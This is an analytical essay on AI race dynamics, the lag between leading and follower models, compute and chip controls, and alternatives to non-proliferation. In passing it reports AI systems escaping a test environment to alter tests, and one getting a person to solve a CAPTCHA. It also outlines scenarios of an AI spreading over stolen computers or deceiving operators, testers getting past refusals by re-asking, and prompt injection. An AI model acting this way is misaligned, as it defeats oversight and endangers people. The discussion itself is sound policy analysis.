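Developers who want to win are also under pressure to cut safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so when μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 1 a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

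Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e to it on average. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en). At that point no team benefits from changing its safety level alone, and the chance of disaster is:

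1 − μ/(en) if μ is less than en, and 0 otherwise

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capabilities and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

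Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous, and a race is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. When capabilities are public, a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety. When teams know only their own capabilities, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

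A team that takes every precaution and loses does not affect the chance of disaster in this model, because only the winner's safety counts. This supports the worry about limited AI, but the model also assumes that a team loses one unit of speed for each unit of safety it adds. At e = 1, a disaster is no worse for a team than losing. A team that believed a disaster would kill everyone, including its own members, would presumably have much lower enmity and take fewer risks.

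Carlsmith explores this possibility with an example of two countries. A country that races alone creates a 50 per cent chance of human extinction, and if its rival gets there first, the chance is 60 per cent. If neither races, it is 10 per cent. As in the earlier game between two developers, each side may do best to match what it expects the other to do. Here, though, the reason to hold back is fear rather than shared benefits, since racing against a rival that holds back raises the risk by 40 percentage points. Carlsmith notes that someone who doesn't believe in the danger may race whatever the others do. His example therefore weakens premise 2 only for developers who share his fears.

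*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such races. Participants played in pairs, choosing repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that each person's attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

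In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest statistical model. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. These findings need a fresh test because the researchers looked for them only after their main predictions had failed. The game's rules also encourage risk-taking. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which has language models play the same game, points out that unsafe development earns more in every round whatever the opponent does. The setback hurts only the player who took the risk, so the experiment cannot show how people would treat a danger to everyone. The results do suggest that players imitate restraint as well as recklessness, which would help a safe design to spread.

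### The performance penalty

If limits make an AI slower, less skilled or less useful, competition favours rivals without those limits. Even a small disadvantage can add up. Suppose users of agents and users of question-answerers start with equal sales, but agents let their users' sales grow by an extra 20 per cent a year. After ten years, the users of question-answerers have 14 per cent of the market. If the advantage is only 2 per cent a year, they still have 45 per cent.

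Gwern's argument that agents should outperform tools doesn't establish by how much, but *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also describes how the gap can grow. In "advanced chess", where human players consult chess programs, people at first improved the results considerably by choosing among the programs' suggestions. From around 2007, however, more and more victories came from exploiting human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks. Keeping a person in charge of each decision may therefore reduce performance little at first, but a great deal once the AI is much better than the person.

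Anthropic has given competition as a reason for changing its safety policy. The company had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the main reason for the new version, released on 24 February 2026, is a collective action problem, because the risk depends on all the leading developers and Anthropic would fall behind if it alone slowed down. In the policy, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is close to the argument against limited AI, except that Anthropic uses it to justify continuing development.

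When one company holds back, rivals sometimes step in quickly, although companies also have an interest in believing that their own restraint would be pointless. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department stopped using them. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, although it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Anthropic also saw some benefit from its restraint, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days.

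LawZero rejects the assumption behind the penalty, claiming that accuracy and safety "reinforce one another". In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio went further and said he expected a Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model trained with the same data and computing power. It would have to reason in explicit steps, a little like a mathematical proof, and it would learn causes, which stay the same when circumstances change. He thought training would cost about as much as it does now. He considers it "locally rational" for companies to race because they don't know how to be both competitive and demonstrably safe, and he expects most of them would choose a method that offered both.

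The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that companies would be investing in the approach if it made AI more capable. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies were too absorbed in competing to give much attention to a different approach. Both explanations are plausible, but companies have had the mathematics since July 2026, so the first weakens with time. In the July safety case, Bengio and colleagues say that competitive predictive performance depends on further premises, separate from those that support safety, so the safety case does not settle whether the approach makes AI more capable. Bengio proposes a comparison that would settle this, in which LawZero trains small models by its own method and tests them against ordinary models of the same size.

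Even if LawZero is right about accuracy, an accurate system is not necessarily autonomous, and Bengio acknowledged in the interview that the world is demanding agents. He proposes building an agent from the Predictor by asking it which actions would achieve a user's goal without causing harm. This might remove the penalty, but it would do so by removing much of the limit on the system's autonomy.

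Even a safe design with no performance penalty would not fully answer premise 2. Bengio told Wiblin that governments would still have to regulate, because some companies would do the wrong thing anyway. He also worried about people who want AIs to replace humanity, and who could remove the safeguards or tell an AI to fend for itself. Such a design would reduce the number of dangerous developers, perhaps by a lot, but there is no reason to expect it to eliminate them.

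### Whether the harm would be irreversible

Yudkowsky supports premise 3 by arguing that an AI much smarter than people could kill everyone before they could respond. In his best-known scenario, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order and persuades someone to mix the results. The mixture becomes a microscopic factory whose products spread through the atmosphere and then strike everyone at once. His main point, which does not depend on this scenario, is that practically all of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try", because if that try fails, no one will be left to learn from the mistake.

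Critics can reply that the harm might be local. An AI that escapes its owner's control might empty one bank's accounts or shut down one country's electricity. That would be terrible, but the rest of the world could still act. The examples in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* are smaller still. One of OpenAI's models broke out of its test environment to repair some faulty tests, and another thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. These cases show that AIs can take the initiative, but not that they can do lasting harm.

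The harm might also be gradual enough for people to stop it. Suppose an AI starts with 1,000 stolen computers and nobody notices for ten days. If the number doubles every day, it has about a million by then. If the number doubles every month, it has about 1,260. Software can spread at the faster rate, but factories, laboratories and armies generally cannot grow that quickly, and an AI that needed them would have to work for a long time where people could see it. Yudkowsky's scenario avoids this obstacle by assuming that a self-replicating technology would work after very little experimentation. Nobody knows whether any intelligence could manage that, and the answer depends on chemistry and engineering as much as on AI.

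A series of smaller accidents could also teach developers how to avoid a large one. Yudkowsky agrees that people can learn a lot from weaker systems, but expects some problems to appear only in stronger ones. An AI has little reason to deceive its operators, for example, until it is capable enough to get away with it. If he is right, a good record with weaker systems would be only limited evidence that stronger ones are safe.

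Gradual harm can also be irreversible. Austin's rabbits took years to spread, and Australia still has them. In the interview, Bengio said that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI is probably even more likely than loss of control, because he now sees a technical way to avoid loss of control. Such a regime might take power gradually, using AI for surveillance, persuasion and weapons, and Bengio thinks it would be much harder to remove than twentieth-century dictatorships. It would not need an AI with its own aims, so even an unconstrained system that obeyed its owners perfectly could make premise 3 true.

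These replies are reasons to think irreversible global harm is less likely than Yudkowsky believes, but the argument can still hold if the probability is much lower. If the chance that an unconstrained system causes such harm, after allowing for defences, is 5 per cent rather than 40, five developers with a combined 41 per cent yearly chance of building one still create a risk of about 2 per cent a year.

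Carlsmith offers a rough way to judge whether a risk is large enough to justify delay. About 0.75 per cent of people now die of ordinary causes each year, and he puts other threats to humanity's survival at 0.1 per cent a year. If safe superintelligence would end both, as he assumes, then another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations receive. Someone who puts the whole risk below 0.1 per cent could therefore reject delay on these grounds, but doubting Yudkowsky's near-certainty is not enough reason to do so.

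## How long a capability can be kept from others

Premise 1 of the argument is that other developers will become able to build an unconstrained system. Researchers can partly test this by measuring how long followers have taken to match the leaders' existing models, though nobody can say how far anyone is from superintelligence. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight models four to nine months behind the best American ones. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

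### How far behind the followers are

A lag of eight months means that the follower's best model performs about as well as the leader's best model did eight months ago. To measure it, an evaluator has to place many models on one scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows its method from exam scoring. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

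p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

CAISI estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then measures a Chinese model's lag by finding when the best American models passed its level. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model it tested in April 2026, lagged by about eight months. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7 per cent of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 had an even chance of solving.

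The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, it was about two months. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one published mathematics competition, but on a programming test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can train for a public test, even by accident, so the longer lags are probably better guides to performance on unfamiliar work. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, but it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results.

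The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, which it uses to compare Chinese models with American ones and open-weight models with closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests only hacking ability, on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later comparison in the same field.

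| Measured by | Followers | Tests | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models since January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
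| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

A developer that trails the leaders can evidently match them at everyday programming and still be well behind in dangerous abilities, which are the main concern of non-proliferation. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the remaining lag at a couple of weeks. But a week after the release, British and American government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which showed a clear gap in hacking ability. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached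 step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

A small difference in scores does not imply a short lag. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a gap of 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models, but a follower might need two weeks or a year to gain those last points. These comparisons also use released models, so the real lag is longer if American laboratories have stronger unreleased ones.

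### What a pause would buy

In 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimated that if the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The measurements from 2026 fit the first estimate well. The second is harder to check because few evaluators track the country in third place.

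Both figures are times to reach today's frontier, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much further away superintelligence is. Suppose the leader is three years from superintelligence and its rival, moving at the same speed, is six months behind. If only the leader pauses, superintelligence will arrive in three and a half years instead of three.

However, the rival may slow down if the leader stops, because the leader would no longer produce methods and models for others to copy. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) therefore assumes that a follower six months behind would need twelve months to catch a leader that had halted. The lag may also be growing. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that it could reach nine months as the United States tightens its controls on chips and on copying.

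### How a capability spreads

Published research spreads most easily, because anyone can read it and nobody can take it back. Google researchers described the transformer in a 2017 paper, and every leading laboratory now uses this design for its language models. Laboratories have since become more secretive, but secrecy may gain them only months. OpenAI announced its first "reasoning" model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it built the model. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published the method. A rival that knows something is possible has a good idea of where to look, and it can also hire people who have done it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists talent, distillation and more efficient methods among the ways laboratories with few chips stay competitive.

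Publishing a model's weights gives others the finished capability, and AISI points out that the company can then no longer monitor all the model's users or ban any of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. AISI gives equal weight to the benefits of open weights, such as keeping data private and letting outsiders do safety research that needs access to the weights.

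Distillation works even if the leader publishes nothing, because a follower can buy access to the leader's model and collect its answers. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing products.

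It is less clear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer, says that Chinese rivals are closing the gap rapidly through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the American accusation. The results may be weak because the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping hackers, so a model trained on their answers would see few examples of that skill. If so, the safeguards slow the spread of the skill as well as its misuse. Distillation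 also requires access to the original model, so a leader could prevent it by keeping its best models to itself, but would lose the income from selling them.

Thieves can copy a model's weights without having to query it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fit on a single hard drive, and an ordinary gigabit connection could transfer them in a little over six hours. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly online within about a week. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model and judged that laboratories could not yet defend themselves against the most capable states. Theft would eliminate the lag at once, but only for the stolen model. The thief would still need chips to run it and expertise to build a better one.

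Chips also cross borders. American export controls prevent Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, from selling its best products to China. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, writes that Chinese companies have used smuggled Nvidia chips and rented others in data centres just outside the country, and describes an American effort in November 2026 to block smuggling, such rentals and distillation. *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, December 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. Huang also said that Nvidia had complied with the controls, and *Jensen Huang hearing* (Newsweek, December 2026) reports that a Justice Department official knew of no evidence against the company.

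Legal chip sales could matter more than smuggling. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028.

### The compute gap

Chips are the part of AI development that spreads most slowly, and China has far fewer of them than the United States. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of a data centre in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's main AI chip designer. They counted cooling units in satellite photographs and used the amount of heat the units could remove to work out how much power the computers inside could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips filled the buildings. They put the site's capacity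 at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The record for a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, a fourteenfold gap is 3.8 doublings, or about 27 months. Chinese hardware at a single site is therefore more than two years behind, although Chinese models are less than a year behind.

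Horinger may not be typical. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* relays a Bloomberg report, based on one anonymous source, that Z.ai has partly switched on a far larger site. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, a full gigawatt would support up to 480,000 H100-equivalents, about 40 per cent of Colossus 2. But filling the site would take over 600,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, and Huawei had sold only about 907,000 in total by March 2026.

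The United States also has nine times as much total AI compute as China, according to Parrack (2026) in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* The gap in new production is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip, explains much of this. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei can obtain within China, and will get 9 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. Nvidia would then produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would match Nvidia's memory but produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power, though this would still be far more than China would otherwise have. *Rethinking Export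 Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that export controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

A shortage of chips matters less if a given capability comes to need fewer of them. If the training compute for a capability falls by a factor r each year, the time it takes to fall from C<sub>1</sub> to C<sub>2</sub> is:

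t = ln(C<sub>1</sub> / C<sub>2</sub>) / ln r

With r = 3, a capability that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train today will take 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3). The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban training above the first amount and monitor training above the second. If research continued at its usual pace, a capability that takes enough training to be banned today could be trained without monitoring within about four years.

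The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much compute a model needed in different years to predict text equally well. The compute needed halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so a hundredfold fall could take from 2.8 to 7.8 years.

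Later work suggests that this average may be too high in some cases and too low in others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) removed individual improvements from small models to measure each one's contribution. These and other improvements from the literature accounted for less than a hundredfold saving in compute, whereas the earlier estimate implies about 22,000-fold over the period. Most of the remainder came from the transformer, which saves more compute in larger models. Someone working with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP may therefore have gained much less than the average implies.

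However, Ho and colleagues measured only how well models predict text, so they left out distillation and most of what developers now do after pre-training. Data from Epoch AI show that these can make a large difference. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a model in May 2025 and the same amount for another in December, which scored four points higher on the index, about half the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which scored 147, and Alibaba released a Qwen model that scored 146. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about a hundred times as much training compute, a difference that should have taken four years to appear, though it calls the estimate speculative. The index also has wide margins of error, and Alibaba is among the companies accused of distillation.

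The threefold yearly fall is also an average, and individual advances can be much larger. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.3 to 46. At the average pace, a saving of that size takes 1.8 years, but the transformer delivered it in one paper. If a similar idea appeared tomorrow, the 4.2 years in the calculation would shrink to 2.4. The authorities who enforce a compute limit can lower it every year to account for gradual change, but they cannot predict when a discovery will come, and other people may be using it by the time the authorities learn of it.

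AI could speed up such discoveries by automating the research. If automation raised the yearly fall in the compute needed from threefold to tenfold, the hundredfold drop would take two years, and at thirtyfold it would take 1.4. Experiments would still need chips, so research may speed up much less than the number of AI researchers would suggest. The need for chips also means that automation could help the leader more than its followers. Parrack argues that a country with nine times the compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so its advantage in chips increasingly becomes an advantage in speed. The leader would then pull ahead of its rivals, while the compute that anyone needs to reach today's frontier would fall faster.

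### What decides how much time there is

These quantities fit into one rough calculation. Suppose a leader has g times as much compute as a follower, the follower's compute grows by a factor k each year, and both use the same methods, which cut the compute requirement by a factor r each year. The follower will reach the leader's present level after:

t = ln g / (ln r + ln k)

If the compute gap is ninefold, the compute required falls threefold a year, and available compute doubles every seven months (about 3.3-fold growth a year), the lag is a little under a year. Actual Chinese lags are mostly shorter, probably because of distillation and more efficient use of chips. A forecast of a nine-month lag once the United States has restricted copying and smuggling is consistent with this.

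| What happens to the follower | Time to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|
| Its compute and the shared methods both keep improving | About 1 year |
| Its compute stops growing, but research continues | 2 years |
| Its compute stops growing, and research slows to r = 1.5 | 5.4 years |
| Somebody publishes or steals the leader's weights | Almost none |

Controls on chips are much more effective when combined with limits on research, but a single leak can make either fail. A single release could also end the delay for small groups. A group with a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute would need more than eight years to train an equal model if it bought no more chips, but it would wait only months if a well-funded company trained a similar model and published the weights, as Chinese companies do now.

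Non-proliferation can currently keep a capability from the nearest rival for months, and perhaps for several years if the strongest developers stop, keep their weights secure and restrict chips and research. Whether that is enough depends on how people use the time. AISI treats the present gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before anyone can use the same capabilities without safeguards.

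## Whether defence could replace non-proliferation

Premise 4 of the argument against relying on limited AI is that a limited system cannot prevent the harm that somebody else's unconstrained system would do. The premise is false if limited AI, or a society that uses it, can stop others from building an unconstrained system or withstand one that they build.

### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

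A pivotal act would forcibly stop all other AI developers. In point 7 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky denies that a harmless AI could do this, because the other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as whoever tries to stop them. If a weak AI were enough to overcome them, people could probably do it without AI. Since people can't, they would need an AI that thinks of things they could not have thought of, and weakness alone would not make such an AI safe. He also considers a gentler plan, in which GPT-4 improves public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, but replies that a careless rival would continue anyway.

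Developers usually make an AI reliable by letting it practise cheaply and safely, perhaps millions of times. In point 11, Yudkowsky adds that an AI couldn't make even 1,000 failed attempts at burning the world's GPUs, because other people would notice. So it would have to succeed in conditions very unlike those it had practised in.

Point 7 rests partly on Yudkowsky's failure to find a weak pivotal act. He also sees no reason why one should exist, but this is only some evidence, not a proof. The point applies directly to an AI with a narrow range or little power, which is safe because it is weak. It applies less well to a question-answerer with no goals, which could be extremely intelligent and might tell people how to carry out a pivotal act themselves. But they would then be following a plan that they could not have devised and might be unable to check. If the plan involved machines that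 copy themselves and hunt for chips, those machines would be just as dangerous as if an autonomous AI had built them.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that no weak pivotal act exists, but takes this as a reason not to attempt a strong one. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he argues that planning such an act does harm long before anyone can carry it out. A laboratory that intends to shut down its rivals by force has to hire people who will go along with this, and other institutions will stop trusting it. Rivals will hear of the plan from former employees, fear for their property and even their safety, and race harder. In the model of racing teams described earlier, doubling the enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 60 per cent when there are five teams, μ = 2 and nobody's capability is known.

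Critch thinks a laboratory could instead show its most surprising results to influential outsiders, who would then help to regulate AI. He wants humanity to have ways of destroying a runaway AI's hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but he objects to AI laboratories being the ones who plan to use them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposes a "pivotal process" in which many states and companies each contribute part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system" made up of a far more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the emitters, and each country might install them on its own territory.

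In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening than his only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. Another commenter suspected that software complex enough to recognise a rogue AI would be complex enough for the AI to hack. A third asked what would happen if a system based in the United States detected a rogue AI in China or Russia.

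Critch's critics also doubt that governments will cooperate. One commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* objected that Critch had shown unilateral action to be difficult, but not harder than getting all the major governments to act together. Critch replied that the commenter was still ignoring the harm that comes from intending the act. He is probably right about the harm, but the objection stands because he offers little evidence that governments would agree. In any case, an immune system that shut down dangerous AI everywhere would itself enforce non-proliferation, though with different enforcers and methods.

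### Guardrails

The guardrail that Bengio's group proposes protects people only from agents whose owners install it, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. Even willing developers may lack a good enough safeguard. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing*, a May 2026 progress report, that no developer, itself included, could yet reliably prevent misuse of models as skilled at hacking as its Claude Mythos Preview. It had therefore withheld that model from the public.

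In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safeguards inside a model will always have this weakness, because whether a task is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. A thief who wants an employee's password might ask one AI to collect public facts about the employee and another to write a persuasive email. Each request looks like ordinary marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences at places an attack has to pass through, such as email filters, web browsers and the companies that sell the materials for a biological weapon.

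This kind of defence doesn't need the attacker's cooperation, because the potential victim installs it and has a strong incentive to do so. It also suits limited AI, since a program can scan emails or DNA orders without any goals or freedom to act. But it protects only those who install it, so a hospital without filters is exposed even if a nearby bank has excellent ones. A superintelligence might also find a route that nobody had thought to guard.

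### A limited AI that designs a stronger defender

Limited AI might instead help people build a superintelligent agent strong enough to fight a rogue one, which is what Bengio and colleagues have in mind if restraint fails. The limited AI would keep its limits, but people's safety would depend on the defending agent's design instead. Once that agent was running, a mistake in its design could be as disastrous as one in any other superintelligent agent.

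Limited AI is therefore a transitional stage in the plan. That is reasonable for someone who expects unconstrained systems to arrive whatever happens, but it doesn't help someone like Aguirre, who favours tools because he thinks nobody can control a superintelligence.

Defenders facing weaker threats could keep more of the limits on their AI. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that human defenders will not be able to match the scale of AI attacks and need autonomous agents to attack their own systems and find out what a real attacker would do. A company could confine such an agent to a copy of its network, where it would choose its own actions but could not act on anything outside. Agents that defend live systems are riskier. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that attackers can use prompt injection, hiding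 instructions in material that the agent will read.

There may also be too little time to develop a superintelligent defender. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He added that Anthropic was not clearly on track to do so.

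Suppose a careless rival is one year from building an unconstrained superintelligence, and a safe defender would take three years to design. If AI makes everyone's research four times as fast, the rival finishes in three months and the defender is ready in nine. The defender is still too late, and people have less time to notice the problem. For the defender to be ready in time, limited AI would have to speed up safety research at least three times as much as it speeds up the rival's work, or something else would have to delay the rival by at least six months. Non-proliferation is the obvious way to delay the rival, so this form of defence may need non-proliferation for a while, even if it would eventually replace it.

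### Resilience and the time to adapt

A different approach is to leave dangerous capabilities in circulation and make society better at coping with them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls the capacity to adapt "resilience" and treats adaptation as a complement to controls on AI's capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and advise policymakers to reject non-proliferation, with limited exceptions.

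Critics argue that global non-proliferation is infeasible to enforce. Many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods, and the cost of training keeps falling. Inspectors can watch a few enormous data centres, but as the cost falls they would have to watch more and more smaller ones. Criminals would ignore a licensing law.

They also argue that non-proliferation creates single points of failure. If it leaves only a few models on the market, a flaw in one affects every product built on it, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers that ran Microsoft Windows. A society that relies on keeping a capability secret may also neglect its other defences, so one leak exposes it completely.

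A simple calculation shows the appeal of relying on several defences rather than on secrecy. If a secret has a 20 per cent chance of leaking each year, it has a 67 per cent chance of leaking within five years. If an attack has to get past four independent defences that each stop half of all attacks, only one in sixteen succeeds. That figure holds only if the defences are independent, though, and an attacker with a good enough AI might beat all four in the same way.

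In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear non-proliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military action, and they think it was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck in AI. That claim is too strong for the most powerful models, since a shortage of advanced chips is holding China back. It is more convincing for capabilities that are already a year or two old.

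In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a beginner make smallpox. Few organisations can reach the frontier because it stays expensive, but a fixed capability gets cheaper every year. She compares this falling cost to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

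Toner proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the period after people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability but before it becomes widely available. During that period, governments could plan for recovery from a large cyberattack, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help electricity and water companies improve their security. She would also lengthen the period through better forecasting and temporary restrictions, such as a delay before anyone publishes an equivalent open model, so her alternative to permanent non-proliferation still includes a temporary form of it.

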